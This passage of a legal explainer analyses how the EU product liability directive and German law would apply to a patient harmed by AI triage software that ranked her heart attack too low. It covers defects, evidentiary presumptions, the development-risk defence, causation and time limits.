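- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used only for work;
- destruction or corruption of data that they do not use professionally.

Under the directive, discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely financial loss do not by themselves lead to liability. A rejected job applicant therefore can't recover lost wages from the maker of the hiring software. If the rejection contributed to a diagnosed depression, that would be a recognised kind of harm. But she would also have to show that the software lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, and few people think of hiring software as safe or unsafe in that sense. She will usually do better suing the employer under discrimination law.

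**What counts as a defect.** A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires, so a long list of warnings does not make an unsafe product safe. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as mistakes caused by a lapse of concentration, so the maker should expect some nurses to accept a ranking without thinking. Under the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

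The patient has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence in a form that people can understand. That evidence could include the risk file and test reports that the maker has to keep under the AI Act.

The court must presume that the software was defective if:

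- the maker fails to disclose the evidence;
- the patient shows that the software breached a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent this kind of harm;
- an obvious malfunction caused the injury, as when a glass bottle explodes in normal use.

The dispute over the AI Act therefore affects product liability too. On the conformity reading, the patient can trigger the presumption by showing that the software is less accurate than Article 15 requires. On the duty-of-care reading, a careful maker has not breached Article 15, so the patient would have to prove the defect another way. A missing log function, which the preamble gives as an example, triggers the presumption on either reading. The maker can rebut the presumption by showing that the software was as safe as people were entitled to expect, but not by showing that its engineers were careful.

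The directive also helps claimants who face excessive technical difficulty, and its preamble mentions machine learning as a possible cause of that difficulty. These claimants need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely, without having to explain how the AI system works.

Liability without fault is less strict than it sounds when the complaint is about a product's design. In the airbag case, the German court held that the safety the public may expect depends in principle on the same objective standards as the manufacturer's duty of care. If German courts keep to this, a patient who argues that the software should have been designed differently will have to show that a safer design was possible and reasonable, which is most of what she would have to prove in a negligence case. Her claim is much easier to prove if the software failed to meet a legal requirement or the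 accuracy its maker declared.

A maker escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, whether or not the maker had it. In a 1997 case on the old directive, Advocate General Tesauro of the Court of Justice gave the example of a study published only in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal, which a European manufacturer could hardly be expected to find. A paper on bias in triage software presented at a major conference would count as accessible, even if nobody at the company had read it.

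The defence is harder to use for software, because a maker that can still send updates keeps control of the product. If, in 2029, researchers publish a way to find the defect, the maker will struggle to rely on what people knew in March 2028. Countries may keep existing rules that exclude the defence if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. They may also exclude it for particular kinds of product. Finland and Luxembourg did not allow it at all under the old directive.

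### The patient's three claims

The table shows how German law applies to four versions of the patient's case, assuming that she can prove the cause of her injury and that Articles 10 and 15 are protective statutes.

| What happened | Negligence | Protective statute | Product liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker never tested the software on patients with unusual symptoms | She wins | She wins | She wins |
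| A supplier mislabelled test data, careful checks missed it, and the software is less accurate than declared | She loses | She loses | She wins |
| No existing method could have revealed the defect | She loses | She loses | She loses, if the maker can prove it |
| The software is as accurate as declared and the remaining risk was acceptable | She loses | She loses | She probably loses |

Reasonable precautions make the greatest difference when the supplier has mislabelled the data. The maker can defeat both fault-based claims by showing that it made sensible checks. Those checks do not help it under product liability, because the labels were wrong from the start and someone could have discovered this. The maker would have to pay the patient and then try to recover the money from its supplier.

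A triage system that performs as declared can still make mistakes without being defective, which makes the patient's claim harder. Nurses also miss heart attacks, and the public cannot expect software to catch all of them. But a court might still find a defect if, for example, a cheap change would have made the software recognise jaw pain.

Causation could be hard to prove even against a maker that did no tests. Suppose the declared rate of missed heart attacks is 1 in 1,000 and the true rate is 4 in 1,000 (both figures are invented). If accurate software would have made one of those four mistakes anyway, the chance that the defect explains the patient's low ranking is

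(4 − 1) ÷ 4 = 75 per cent.

German courts normally want something closer to certainty, so she could lose a negligence claim even though the maker was careless. Under the directive, the court must presume the causal link if the software is defective and her injury is of a kind that such a defect typically causes. Heart damage after a long wait is probably that kind of injury. The maker could try to rebut the presumption by pointing to the other 25 per cent, and she could reply that a likely link is enough in a case as technical as hers. She would also need a doctor's evidence that faster treatment would probably have saved her heart muscle.

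The nurse's mistake would not reduce what the maker owes the injured woman under the directive, although she may also have a claim against the hospital. She has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and the company responsible. The log of her ranking may be gone long before those three years end, because the AI Act's minimum period for keeping logs is six months.
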